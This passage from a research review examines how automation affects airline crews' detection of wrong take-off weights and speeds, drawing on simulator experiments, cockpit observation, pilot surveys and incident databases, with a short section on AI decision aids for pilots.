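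The pilots also tended to remember cues that were absent, because they would have expected them. A crew may therefore sincerely report having compared two weights when they did not.

In another of Skitka's experiments, pairs of students missed events and followed wrong instructions about as often as people working alone. This suggests that a second person adds little protection when both people watch the same screen and neither has a separate source to check. It is weak evidence about airline pilots, though, because the students were not a trained crew with separate duties.

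### Flying without the automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) took automation away from 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, with nearly three quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer.

The pilots could still fly by hand, though only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, turned off. When they had to fly the arrival that way, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. Speed and altitude errors were somewhat more common than with the autopilot, but not significantly so.

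The pilots did much worse at navigation. They had to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (a climb away without landing) using radio beacons and paper charts. Fifteen tuned the first beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they remembered how to use the equipment. After that, four failed to set the final approach course printed on the chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading for the missed approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

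Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, and secretly switched off the warnings that would normally announce it.

| Pilots out of 16 who | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |

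Almost all the pilots noticed that something was odd, but many did not look at the instruments that could have shown what it was. All five pilots who failed to cross-check the altimeter left their altitude. So did seven of the 11 who did cross-check, perhaps because they looked too late or believed the wrong instrument. A crew that notices a suspicious take-off speed likewise still has to find a source that can show whether it is right, and then act on it.

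### What pilots think about while automation flies

An experimenter asked the pilots in the simulator about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. Casner and Schooler had used the same method in an earlier study of airline pilots' thoughts (2014). With the autopilot on, pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time. This fell to 12 per cent when they flew by hand with the flight director, and to 7 per cent when they flew by hand without it.

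These stray thoughts correlated with errors in navigation (0.56) but not measurably with errors in hand-flying. Pilots whose minds wandered more also took longer to resolve the false airspeed.

Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots have stopped following the flight closely when the computer navigates, and so get none of the practice it would provide. This fits the theory of dependence and is more specific than the claim that automation erodes skill. Pilots who use the same equipment may keep or lose the skill depending on what they do with the spare time.

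The evidence for this is thin, because with 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.83. The correlation also can't establish the direction of cause, and some people may be both more distractible and worse at navigating, whatever they fly.

### Lost skill or lack of practice?

Casner and colleagues did not test mental calculation, although airlines expect crews to back up the computer's point for starting descent with a rough calculation of their own. They also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so the results can't establish how much skill the pilots used to have. The pilots said that they had once been well trained in navigating by beacon, but that none of them practised it any more. The results are what one would expect from people out of practice.

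An older experiment, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), tested the same people before and after a break. According to Casner and colleagues, hand-flying skills held up quite well after four months without practice, while mental skills, a group that includes calculating and remembering procedures, deteriorated significantly. The pilots had stopped flying altogether, so automation did not cause the decline.

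*Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018) examined calculation more directly. Students with no flying experience learned to work out headings, speeds, distances and fuel with a circular slide rule, and practised until they got every answer right. They then did similar problems in five sessions, two weeks apart. Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions, but different groups used different tools in between.

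| Tool in the three middle sessions | Students | Correct in first session | Correct in last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule | 18 | 70% | 50% |
| Slide rule and electronic calculator in turn | 12 | 83% | 47% |
| Electronic calculator | 16 | 77% | 37% |

Scores fell by 40 percentage points in the calculator group and by 20 in the slide-rule group, a difference that just reached statistical significance. Students in the calculator group also rated their workload higher when they had to go back to the slide rule. Using a calculator seems to have been a poor substitute for practising the calculation.

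But the experiment had no group that did nothing in the middle sessions. If such a group had also lost 40 points, the calculator's only harm would have been to replace practice. The students were also beginners who never learned which of their answers were wrong, which may be why even those who kept practising got worse. A captain who had used tables for 20 years would probably forget more slowly.

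Estimating matters more than calculating when a crew checks a computed figure. Volz also interviewed six experienced pilots, who preferred to estimate the answer themselves and leave the exact sums to automation. They thought pilots develop a sense of what looks right by first learning to do the sums by hand. If so, pilots who never learned to calculate from tables may lack that sense.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the FAA, found that pilots' ability to estimate may fade when they don't fly. It compared 24 Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 pilots in three groups of eight: those who were current, those who had not flown for six to 12 months, and those who had not flown for one to two years. Estimating, and collecting and combining information, seemed more vulnerable than planning, predicting and communicating. The groups were small, and the study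 tested time away from flying, not use of automation.

Half of the 24 pilots had trouble entering a holding pattern into the FMS and verifying it, regardless of how recently they had flown. Regular flying evidently does not keep this skill fresh, perhaps because crews seldom need it.

Lack of practice is therefore the best-supported answer. If pilots had lost the skill permanently, a short refresher would not bring it back, but none of these experiments gave pilots a refresher in estimating and then tested them again. For an airline, the distinction affects the remedy more than the risk, because a pilot who is only out of practice may still accept 129 knots.

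### Decision aids that use artificial intelligence

Developers are building aids for decisions that crews still make themselves, such as where to land after a failure. EASA (2025) has proposed technical guidance, including on human factors, for artificial intelligence (AI) that assists people or works with them as a team. Linköping University's *HAIKU* page describes a project to develop assistants that help pilots replan a route or recover from being startled. Few published studies have tested how pilots respond when such an aid is wrong.

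Zhang and colleagues came close to this kind of experiment when they tested an aid for diversions, in which a flight has to land somewhere other than planned. Thirty-two professional pilots made a series of diversion decisions using one of four versions of a display. After an emergency, one version recommended up to three airports. Another made no recommendations but gave hints throughout the flight, for example by highlighting an airport with a wet runway. A third combined the two, and a fourth had no AI.

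The researchers expected the hints to reduce overreliance but slow pilots down. Pilots who had the hints thought more about matters beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they had both hints and recommendations. This supports the lesson from the storm routes that people reason better about a proposal when they have already looked at the situation. But interrupting this reasoning could undo the benefit. Pilots also need to do more than think beyond a system's limits to reject its advice when it is wrong.

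Language models can produce such advice as text. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes a tool that connects a language model to a flight simulator and the aircraft's manuals so that it can recommend, for example, an alternate airport after a system failure. An initial evaluation with professional pilots explored whether the recommendations were relevant, but a pilot may find advice relevant and still fail to notice when it is wrong.

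A recent experiment without AI, *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), is closer to the case of a wrong performance figure. Researchers fed pilots false satellite positions. Novices often trusted the GPS too much despite visible inconsistencies, while experts were more cautious. The student pilots had reported less confidence, so their behavior did not match what they said, as with the students who followed an aid they thought unreliable. The most common bias was looking for information that confirmed a first guess, and even experienced pilots could reason in biased ways when they lacked clear cues.

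NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ significantly between experience levels, so a low or ordinary score did not show who was trusting a false position too much.

### Failures every few minutes

In Skitka's first experiment, the aid failed about once every five and a half minutes. Critics can reasonably object that this differs from the situation of an airline crew at the gate, whose performance calculator may give sound figures for years.

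The difference probably makes the experiments understate dependence, because people who keep meeting errors have a reason to look for them. Suppose that one figure in 10,000 is badly wrong. A pilot who checks one figure on each of 400 flights a year would expect to find one error in 25 years, and each uneventful check would make the next seem less necessary. The students met errors much more often and were explicitly warned, but they still missed two in five of the events that the aid did not flag.

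Researchers know about this problem but can't easily avoid it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision aids for medical emergencies, used a simulated aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. The researchers wanted enough wrong recommendations to measure overreliance, but not so many that participants would stop trusting the aid. The error rate for the storm routes was no more realistic, with one poor proposal in four flights.

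Low stakes have the opposite effect. Mistakes in a simulator don't kill anyone, and students or paid volunteers may follow a computer simply to finish sooner. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks suited to their work. Five of the nine that did used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker where experts did realistic work.

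This second bias affects Skitka's students more than the airline pilots in the other experiments. None of the experiments measured either bias, so nobody can convert their percentages into a rate of missed errors per departure. Comparisons within an experiment are more trustworthy, because both groups faced the same artificial conditions. Those conditions can't easily explain why students with an aid missed over ten times as many of the same events as students without one.

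## Observing and questioning working crews

Simulator crews don't have to sign for fuel, wait for missing passengers or talk to the cabin crew while they prepare a take-off. A 1994 experiment on the flight management system left out entering take-off data because pilots in training had found it easy and ground tasks seemed to involve less time pressure. The Applied Anthropology Laboratory in Paris took this as a reason to watch crews on real flights.

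Its study followed two incidents, in 2004 and 2006, in which airliners scraped their tails on Paris runways after their crews used take-off speeds for much lighter aircraft. Air France and Corsairfly, the airlines involved, let two observers sit with each crew. One noted conversations, visitors and unexpected events, while the other noted what the pilots read, wrote and typed. They merged their notes into a single chronology. The introduction mentions 16 trips, but the study lists 14 flights and most of its graphs cover 13. The crews flew Airbus A320s and A330s and Boeing 747s and 777s, and got their take-off speeds from a printed card, a laptop or a binder of tables.

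### The last hour before take-off

On 11 of 13 flights, the crew entered the zero fuel weight into the FMS twice. They usually typed a forecast when they reached the cockpit, or a figure the operations office gave them by radio, and replaced it when the final loadsheet arrived. The early entry lets the FMS estimate the fuel burn, which the crew can compare with the flight plan. On one flight, the crew noticed that the loadsheet gave the wrong basic weight for the aircraft and asked for another loadsheet. They entered the corrected weight four minutes before leaving the stand.

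Crews who worked out their speeds in the cockpit did so between 60 and 16 minutes before take-off. On five of the 14 flights, the crew calculated before they had the final loadsheet. Nine of the 19 weights that the observers saw crews use in calculations were forecasts.

On a 747 flight from Paris Orly to Martinique, the cabin crew called the captain because two passengers were missing, and the captain announced a delay. The final loadsheet then arrived, showing that 500 kg of freight had been unloaded. The captain changed the zero fuel weight in the FMS to 247.5 tonnes and rechecked the total, and the co-pilot compared it with the flight papers. The co-pilot then handed the laptop to the captain, who looked through its entries and typed its speeds, 147, 162 and 172 knots, into the FMS. The FMS suggested 148 knots instead of 147, a difference the captain called insignificant. The co-pilot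 checked the FMS screen but could not see the laptop.

Around the same time, the co-pilot updated the air pressure on the laptop, the captain made another announcement, and the cabin crew asked whether they could close the doors. Fifteen minutes before take-off, the pilots had just read out 247.5 in their checklist when the ground staff interrupted them.

A 500 kg correction changes the speeds of such a heavy aircraft by less than a fifth of a knot, according to the square-root rule. The crew still had to process the correction, because they couldn't know it was trivial until they had looked. Crews who often see corrections this small may also come to expect that a new loadsheet changes nothing important.

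The observers recorded interruptions on nine of the 13 flights in their table. These are some of them:

| Minutes before take-off | Flight | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 76 and 75 | Orly to St Maarten | Cabin crew come in twice, once with a bottle of water, while the captain checks and enters the route |
| 64 and 59 | Martinique to Orly | Operations staff contact the captain; the co-pilot interrupts the captain about fuel |
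| 43 | Beirut to Paris | Cabin crew interrupt as the co-pilot explains the planned take-off |
| 35 | Paris to Beirut | Two interruptions while the captain checks limits, after which the captain starts again |
| 15 | Orly to Martinique | Ground staff interrupt the checklist |
| 2 | Beirut to Paris | Cabin crew ask for oxygen for a passenger |

On the St Maarten flight, the captain found about 15 minutes later that the route contained the wrong runway. The observers linked the mistake to the interruptions.

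The laboratory's observers recorded conversations, figures handled, entries and interruptions, so the rising workload it reported was strictly rising task demand. No pilot rated the effort, and no comparison group of crews did the same departures entirely by hand. The observations show that the remaining work is concentrated late, but not whether this concentration was worse than with paper tables.

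### What a card keeps and a screen loses

Crews with a printed card calculated the speeds earlier than crews with a laptop or binder, and some waited a long time before typing them into the FMS. The card showed the weight and weather next to the speeds, so the pilots could check them later. Crews with a laptop or binder entered the speeds almost as soon as they had calculated them, because they could no longer see the inputs once they switched off the laptop or closed the binder. They therefore had to check everything while the captain was already handling two devices, and picking up the loadsheet as well looked difficult to the observers.

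The two groups also checked different things. Several crews with a card copied the final take-off weight onto it and compared it with the weight used for the calculation, but did not explicitly compare the speeds with those the FMS suggested. Crews with a laptop usually compared the speeds, but checked the inputs only mentally. The observers rarely saw a crew make both comparisons.

No crew compared the take-off weight across all three places it appeared: the loadsheet, the card or laptop, and the FMS. That comparison would expose an entry of 170 tonnes instead of 230. Instead, one pilot often read the speeds aloud while the other checked that they had appeared in the FMS. A pilot who can't see the source can only confirm that the speeds entered match those read aloud. One co-pilot addressed this problem on three flights by copying the laptop's speeds into the flight papers.

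A paper card also helped a 777 crew who forgot to enter the takeoff speeds into the FMS. The aircraft did not prevent the takeoff, and the crew called out V1 and VR from the card.

These differences suggest that a tablet can remove arithmetic and still make checking harder, because it shows the inputs for less time. But all the laptop flights were on 747s, so differences between fleets and their procedures may explain part of the pattern. A tablet that keeps the weight on the screen next to the speeds would avoid much of the problem.

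### Weights that need converting

The laboratory inspected the FMS screens of the 777, the 747 and the Airbus A340 and found several small obstacles to comparing weights, besides differences in units and abbreviations. Working documents generally listed the zero fuel weight first and the take-off weight last, but the two Boeing screens showed the total at the top and the zero fuel weight at the bottom. None of the screens showed whether a weight was a forecast or final.

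The Boeing screens also showed the aircraft's current total weight rather than its take-off weight. At the gate, the FMS on the invented flight would show 230.5 tonnes and the loadsheet would show 230, because the FMS includes the half tonne of fuel for taxiing. Both figures are right, but the pilots have to subtract the taxi fuel to confirm this, or get used to accepting figures that don't quite match.

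Late changes are also difficult because the crew may have to visit the FMS pages in an unusual order. The laboratory describes an experiment by Fennell and colleagues (2006) with 22 military transport pilots who were new to their FMS. The chance of an error in finding the right page was 6 per cent when labels guided every step, 13 per cent when the pilot had to remember one step, and 74 per cent when the pilot had to remember two. The tasks involved radios, navigation and flight plans rather than take-off figures, but the results still give good reason to expect problems when a new runway or weight makes a busy crew use the pages in an unusual order.

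The working group reviewed ten earlier accidents and incidents. In nine, the main failure occurred when somebody calculated the speeds, and in the other a pilot mistyped V1. In three of the nine, the crew had used the zero fuel weight instead of the take-off weight in a laptop or ground computer calculation. These findings did not support the group's initial assumption that crews were typing wrong weights into the FMS. The dangerous entry was usually made before the speeds reached the FMS, so a careful check of the FMS weight would not find it.

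### What 30 pilots remembered

Corsairfly gave a questionnaire to all its pilots, and 19 captains and 11 co-pilots returned it. Half of the 30 said that wrong figures or settings had reduced, or could have reduced, the safety margins of a take-off during their time at the airline. The study's conclusion refers to them as "crews", but they answered as individuals.

They described 15 cases. Five involved weights, five the runway, two the aircraft's configuration, two the speeds and one the thrust. Crews caught most of them during cockpit checks or briefings, but at least four were discovered only during the take-off run or later. One pilot found the wrong weight while rereading the loadsheet in the air.

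The survey shows that such errors were familiar to working pilots, but it can't provide an error rate. The question covered a pilot's whole career at Corsairfly, the study doesn't say how many pilots received the form, and two pilots might have described the same flight. One of the tail strikes that led to the study happened at the airline, so pilots with an error to report may have been more likely to reply. But the form asked for rank, aircraft type and years of experience, and some pilots may have preferred not to admit an error.

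When asked about the main constraints before take-off, 15 pilots named time and 12 named the number of people who interrupted them. Only two specifically mentioned the late loadsheet, which the observers thought set the timing of everything else. The pilots and observers probably disagree less than this suggests, because a pilot notices being rushed while an observer timing the work can see which document everyone is waiting for.

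### A sense of the right size

The survey seems to contradict the laboratory's argument, drawn from Hutchins, that gross errors go undetected because pilots don't know, or no longer know, what take-off speeds are normal. The most common strategy, reported by eight of the 30 pilots, was to keep typical values in mind and use a simple mental rule linking weight and speed.

Some pilots named this strategy, but only one of the 15 cases clearly involved catching an error with it. In that case, a pilot on an older 747 worked out mentally that the speeds were wrong although the weight was right. The other 22 pilots may also have had a sense of magnitude and not mentioned it, because the survey question was open. Pilots were not asked to estimate a speed from a weight, either by the observers or in the questionnaire, so the study did not measure whether they had lost this sense. That loss is a plausible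 explanation of the errors, based on incident reports and a theory of memory.

Even pilots who have a sense of what the figures should be may find it little help on an unusual flight. One respondent described a 747 that took off with no load and only 20 tonnes of fuel, so its zero fuel weight was about 180 tonnes and its total weight 200. Somebody entered the total as the zero fuel weight, and the crew discovered the error only when they worked out their approach speeds. It was hard to notice because the two weights were close and long-haul crews rarely fly such a light aircraft.

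The laboratory proposes that crews add up the parts of the weight before they look at the result. On the invented flight, the aircraft weighs 122 tonnes, the load about 48 and the fuel 60, for a total of 230 tonnes. The crew should therefore expect to raise the nose at around 150 knots. A table in the cockpit could show an acceptable range of speeds for pilots who don't remember them. The laboratory preferred this kind of overall check to more comparisons of single items because extra checks would add to the workload and might weaken the existing ones.

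The proposal is sensible, and one 747 captain already did something similar, estimating V2 from the weight with a single calculation before seeing the laptop's answer. The method is less useful if the pilots take the load from the same wrong loadsheet. It also takes time, though crews could do it early with forecast weights and repeat it only after a large change.

### Checks on ordinary flights

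The French observers watched the preparation of a few flights closely. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, looked at how crews carry out routine checks from the gate to landing. Berman, an airline pilot, sat on the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, during 60 flights at three airlines. He noted every deviation from the written procedures, however small, and recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight, with a range of one to 38. The rate per opportunity was probably well below 1 per cent, because crews have many opportunities to deviate. One airline's checklists alone contained 197 challenges and responses.

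One procedure Berman observed had crews compare the final weight and balance with the FMS just after pushback, so they usually did it during pushback, while starting the engines or beginning to taxi across a crowded apron. This is good evidence that checking late figures can fall in the busiest minutes, as the displacement theory predicts. However, the cause was a written procedure that the airline could change, not the calculating equipment itself.

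In 43 cases, pilots responded to a checklist item without looking at it, before looking at it, or by saying that it was set correctly when it wasn't. Dismukes and Berman suggest that some of these pilots were remembering the same action from an earlier flight, perhaps only hours before. Others may have looked at the item and seen what they expected to see. A pilot who has compared two matching weights hundreds of times could look at 170 and 230 and see a match. The habit of checking can also fade unnoticed, because skipping a check usually has no consequences. Dismukes and Berman describe these explanations as somewhat speculative, and an observer can't confirm them by watching the crew.

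Crews corrected only 18 per cent of the deviations. They left out 113 required verifications, and only one of these omissions was corrected. Earlier studies found higher rates. Airline observers reported that crews caught 36 per cent of errors, and Thomas and Petrilli found 63 per cent in a simulator. Berman's figure is lower partly because he counted trivial lapses, including 137 late or missing calls of "1,000 feet to go" before the aircraft levelled off. His figure is not the chance that a crew will catch a wrong take-off weight. But crews caught more of the deviations that were easy to notice, such as wrong settings on the autopilot panel, and a wrong weight is not usually easy to notice before take-off.

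### Captains, first officers and silence

Captains corrected 27.9 per cent of the first officer's deviations when the first officer was flying, while first officers corrected 12.1 per cent of the captain's when the captain was flying. Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet more often. In simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, first officers tended to hint at a problem where captains gave a command, and they were less likely to speak up if the error would embarrass the captain. Pilots of both ranks most often said they kept quiet because the error seemed minor.

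On the French 747 flights, the captain typed the speeds and the co-pilot checked them. If Berman's result applies to data entry, the less effective checker was doing the checking. It may not apply, because most of the deviations he counted had nothing to do with take-off figures. Swapping the roles might also leave the captain too busy to check properly.

Some crews had found ways to make checking easier. In one, the first officer paused before activating a change to the FMS, and the captain deliberately read the first officer's screen. They did this for every such change for the rest of the flight. A pause like this gives the other pilot a chance to speak before there is an error to criticise.

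Half of the Corsairfly pilots named time as a constraint, but observation doesn't back this up. In Berman's sample, crews on the 15 late flights did not deviate significantly more than the others. Fifteen flights are too few to rule out an effect. A late departure also isn't necessarily rushed, and a flight can leave on time because the crew hurried through a late loadsheet.

Berman was also the only observer, so nobody could check his counts. He found more procedural and checklist deviations on the aircraft he knew best. He judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, and he was sometimes writing when the crew was busiest. He therefore probably missed some errors during the minutes that matter most for late figures.

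Crews may also behave differently when someone is watching. Pilots normally take turns to fly, but captains flew 37 of the 60 flights, and Dismukes and Berman wonder whether some chose to fly because of the observer. An imbalance that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. In the French study, the observers became involved in what they were observing. Their notes on the Martinique flight record that they were not the two missing passengers.

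### What pilots write about automation

Surveys reach many more pilots than an observer in the jump seat can, but their questions usually cover the whole cockpit. Mitchell, Vermeulen and Naidoo (2009), in *Flying Glass*, compared surveys of 1,372 British pilots in 1991, 163 pilots at an American aeronautical university in 2001 and 262 pilots at a South African airline in 2008. The British pilots, especially the older ones, tended to view computers' effect on their workload favourably. Younger pilots worried more about losing their flying skills. Most respondents in the American survey said that advanced aircraft had too much automation, though they tended to favour it overall.

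Of the South African pilots, 172 added comments. They mentioned electronic cockpits 96 times, never negatively, and in 43 of those cases they also praised the awareness of the flight that the displays gave them. They were more cautious about automation. One wrote, "The technology is only as good as the information programmed into it." The pilots referred to stress or workload 38 times. Those aged 45 to 54 made 22 of these references, although they were less than a third of those who commented. Wiener's three-year study of Boeing 757 crews, published in 1989, had similarly found that pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors.

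We can learn little from this enthusiasm about calculating take-off figures. A pilot who likes a moving map may praise the whole cockpit because of it. Crews in the simulator likewise praised new displays that hadn't changed their workload ratings. People with strong opinions are also more likely to write a comment, and all the South African pilots worked for one airline.

The South African comments contained only six references to errors. At Corsairfly, where the questionnaire asked directly about wrong take-off data, half of the respondents remembered a case. Berman, who wrote down everything he saw, recorded at least one deviation on every flight and a total of 40 problems with using the FMS. The airlines and definitions differ, but the methods probably explain much of the contrast. Pilots can't report mistakes they never noticed, and they have little reason to remember one they corrected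 in seconds.

For the same reason, one conclusion of the French study needs care. As the ATSB summarises it, errors in take-off figures are frequent, but airlines' procedures and crews generally catch them. The survey supports the claim that errors are frequent, at least in the sense that many pilots have met them, but it can't show that they are generally caught. A modest error in weight on a long runway may have no visible effect, and the crew would then have nothing to report. Counting those errors would require recalculating the figures for flights that seemed normal.

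## Incident reports and recorded flight data

The observers in working cockpits watched fewer than 100 flights, all of which ended safely. Researchers use incident reports and investigation files to study wrong figures that the crew did not catch. These records are drawn from many millions of departures but describe only a tiny fraction of them.

In the United States, airline staff can report safety problems voluntarily and in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. People who report an unintentional violation are generally not penalised for it. The system received more than 37,000 reports in 2000 and more than 48,000 in 2009. Berman and colleagues searched its airline reports from those ten years for terms such as "zero fuel" and "laptop". Of the 1,116 matches, 246 concerned wrong performance data. They analysed a random 100 of these, which described 112 errors.

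### Where the errors began

Ground staff made 69 of the 112 errors and pilots made 43. For 73 errors, the reports had enough detail to identify the step that went wrong; 34 of those began on the ground and 39 on the flight deck. This narrower count includes nearly all the pilots' errors but only half of the ground staff's, because pilots wrote 98 of the 100 reports. They knew what had happened in the cockpit, but often not which agent had miscounted the bags.

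| Step | Errors | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining cargo weights | 15 | Most often, ground staff entered a wrong weight |
| Calculating weight and balance | 20 | 11 wrong entries, 8 wrong sums, 1 late or missing message |
| Checking against the aircraft's limits | 13 | 5 failures to update after a change, 4 missing checks, 4 wrong inputs |
| Entering figures in the FMS | 5 | Mostly the wrong source or the wrong unit |
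| Setting the flaps | 5 | 4 wrong settings, 1 crew that forgot the flaps |

Pilots made all nine of the errors in which someone failed to update a figure or check a limit. The flap errors happened after the calculation, so a better calculator would not have prevented them. One crew's laptop gave a flap setting of 15 degrees, and the pilots discussed this unusual setting before departure. After starting the engines, they set their usual 5 degrees out of habit, and the aircraft used nearly all of the runway.

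In 77 of the 112 cases, the pilots had received wrong information from the ground, and in 64 of those nobody caught the error in time. Giving pilots more spare attention can improve their chance of noticing a mistake made in the cargo shed, but it can't prevent the mistake.

### Fewer wrong sums, more wrong entries

At one large airline that Berman and colleagues consulted, agents used to add up the weights by hand, and their most common mistake was to be off by 10,000 lb (4.5 tonnes) when adding the fuel. A computer now does the addition, and that error has disappeared. The airline is now most vulnerable to errors in the counts and weights that agents enter.

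Entry errors can be just as large. On another flight, an agent entered 33 passengers instead of 133, which made the calculated weight 19,000 lb (8.6 tonnes) too low. The crew noticed the low weight and remarked that they would take off like a rocket, but they didn't question it. One of them wrote afterwards that since the airline had introduced a computer-generated form, "I have stopped looking for math errors". Recognizing that a figure is unusual therefore isn't enough if nobody acts on it.

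The airline's experience is good evidence that automation can remove a particular arithmetic error. The 100 reports are weaker evidence of a general shift from arithmetic errors to data entry errors. Eight of the 20 weight-and-balance errors were arithmetic errors, six of them made by pilots, because some crews were still adding by hand. The reports also don't show how many departures used each method.

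Few of the pilots' errors were simple typing mistakes. In four of the five FMS cases, the pilot had the wrong number before typing anything:

- One crew took the speeds from the card for 270,000 lb when the aircraft weighed 370,000.
- Another entered a temperature in Fahrenheit where the FMS expected Celsius.
- A third looked at the fuel gauges and saw the amount they expected, which was 3,000 lb more than the tanks held.
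- The last crew used the planned weights because the final ones had not arrived.

Berman and colleagues classify the fifth case as a pure keyboard error, but the digits were correct in this case too. The first officer typed the zero fuel weight into the take-off weight box, an error of 39,000 lb (17.7 tonnes). A second pilot who only checked that the screen showed the intended digits would have missed all five errors.

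Five cases are too few to show how rarely pilots mistype, and the finding doesn't apply to ground staff. Two fuel weights from the ground were missing a digit, with 13,100 lb instead of 113,100 and 12,000 instead of 120,000. The first aircraft struck its tail on take-off, and the second lost speed in the cruise. Pilots' reports seldom show whether the agent misread, misheard or mistyped.

The computer itself was occasionally at fault. A laptop that had become very cold gave one crew a wrong trim setting. The nose rose by itself during the take-off run, and the crew abandoned the take-off at high speed.

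### What the crews caught

Of the 112 errors, 20 were caught before they put the flight at risk, 16 by flight crews, two by ground staff and two by automatic systems. Thirteen of the crews' reports describe how they caught the error. In two, a prescribed check revealed it, and in the other 11 the pilots felt that something was wrong and investigated on their own initiative.

One of the 11 pilots received a datalink message saying that the aircraft was out of balance. This seemed odd for a normal load, so the pilot called the dispatcher and they worked out the balance by hand. On the next flight the same system sent a V1 of minus 35 knots. The pilot wrote that a V1 of 122 would have been more worrying, because the correct value was 145 and 122 would not have looked obviously wrong.

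This is stronger evidence for the value of a sense of magnitude than the Corsairfly survey, where only one of 15 cases clearly involved it. But the figure of 11 in 13 is probably too high for ordinary flights, because pilots are more likely to report an error they caught on a hunch, which makes a good story, than one they found and corrected during a routine check.

The figure of 20 in 112, or 18 per cent, is not a reliable estimate of the share of errors that crews catch. Pilots seldom report errors they have caught, which lowers the proportion, but they also can't report errors that nobody noticed, which raises it. Berman and colleagues conclude that the net effect can't be determined.

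The researchers also used the narratives to judge what had contributed to each error. They found time pressure in 22 cases, rushing in 20, failure to cross-check in 19 and a sudden peak in workload in seven, with some errors having several causes. Among the 16 errors with the most serious consequences, they found time pressure in two and a workload peak in none. A more common factor, found in six of the 16, was that the discrepancy didn't stand out.

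These reports do not show that workload matters little, because eleven of those 16 errors began with ground staff or dispatchers, and the pilots who reported them could not know how rushed those people were. Berman and colleagues also call their own judgements highly subjective.

### What investigators find

Investigators can question everyone involved and examine the recorded data, so their files are more reliable about individual cases than a pilot's account. But they investigate very few flights. The ATSB found 31 occurrences between January 1989 and June 2009, 11 connected to Australia and 20 elsewhere.

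Incidents involving errors such as a wrong speed were difficult to find because databases tend to file them under what happened, such as a tail strike, a rejected take-off or a control problem. The ATSB therefore searched for many kinds of event and for words such as "transpose" and "wrong".

| | Australian cases (11) | Foreign cases (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew used the wrong figure | 2 | 11 |
| Crew entered a figure incorrectly | 3 | 4 |
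| Crew did not update a figure | 3 | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 3 | 3 |
| Some effect on the flight | 6 | 20 |

The foreign cases include 11 tail strikes and look much more dangerous than the Australian ones, mainly because the two sets came from different sources. The Australian cases were mostly incidents that pilots had reported but nobody had investigated. For the rest of the world, the ATSB relied on accident databases and published investigations, which rarely include uneventful flights.

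The ATSB also listed the factors that contributed to the foreign cases. Failures to monitor or check were the most common individual actions, accounting for 22 of the 53 counted in one chapter. Another chapter gives a total of 51, but the proportion is about the same.

This result is almost inevitable, given how the cases were selected. A wrong figure leads to a tail strike only if every check misses it, so nearly every investigated case will include a failed check. The finding is useful for learning how checks fail, but it can't show how often they work.

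The files contain little about workload. The ATSB identified high workload as a factor once, time pressure five times and distraction four times. Inexperience or lack of recent practice with the task came up 11 times, more than any other condition on the flight deck. Some of these pilots had previously flown another type of aircraft on which the wrong weight or speed would have been normal, so their sense of a reasonable figure came from that aircraft.

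Conditions had changed in 15 of the 31 cases. For example, the crew was given a different runway or a revised loadsheet, or their calculator had stopped working. This fits the theory that automation leaves crews with awkward work at a late stage. But changes are common on ordinary flights too, and most of the French crews entered the zero fuel weight twice. If half of all departures involve such a change, 15 out of 31 is about what chance would produce.

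Henriqson and colleagues reviewed 22 occurrences since 1991, according to Berman and colleagues. Ten ended in a tail strike with damage, six had no consequence, three reduced the safety margins, two led to a rejected take-off and one aircraft left the runway. Henriqson and colleagues warned that their list was not exhaustive. To explain why checks fail, they compared a captain who repeats the first officer's entries in the same order to someone who checks 2 × 3 by pressing the same keys again. This confirms the multiplication but not that 2 and 3 were the right numbers.

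### A list of 118 occurrences

The longest list is in EASA's *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025), which the agency published to support a proposed rule on warning systems. It contains 118 officially investigated occurrences worldwide from 1998 to 2023: 18 accidents, 74 serious incidents and 26 incidents. They killed 283 people.

| Type of error | All 118 | The 18 accidents |
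|---|---|---|
| Wrong runway or starting position | 55 | 2 |
| Zero fuel weight used as take-off weight | 14 | 5 |
| Other wrong take-off weight | 17 | 6 |
| Other errors in weight or balance | 14 | 3 |
| Wrong temperature, thrust, speeds or aircraft settings | 18 | 2 |

Almost half of the listed cases, 55 in all, concern the aircraft's position. In 23 of them the aircraft was in the planned place, but the crew had entered a different runway or intersection in the computer, so these are also data entry errors. In 26 others the entry was correct but the aircraft was in the wrong place. In the remaining six the crew had not taken account of a notice about the runway, for example that part of it was closed.

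Wrong take-off weights account for about a quarter of the occurrences but 11 of the 18 accidents. They may well be more dangerous than other errors, since entering too low a weight produces both low speeds and low thrust. However, controllers can easily see an aircraft take off from the wrong intersection, while a wrong weight may go unnoticed until the tail hits the runway. Position errors without consequences are therefore more likely to be recorded than weight errors without consequences.

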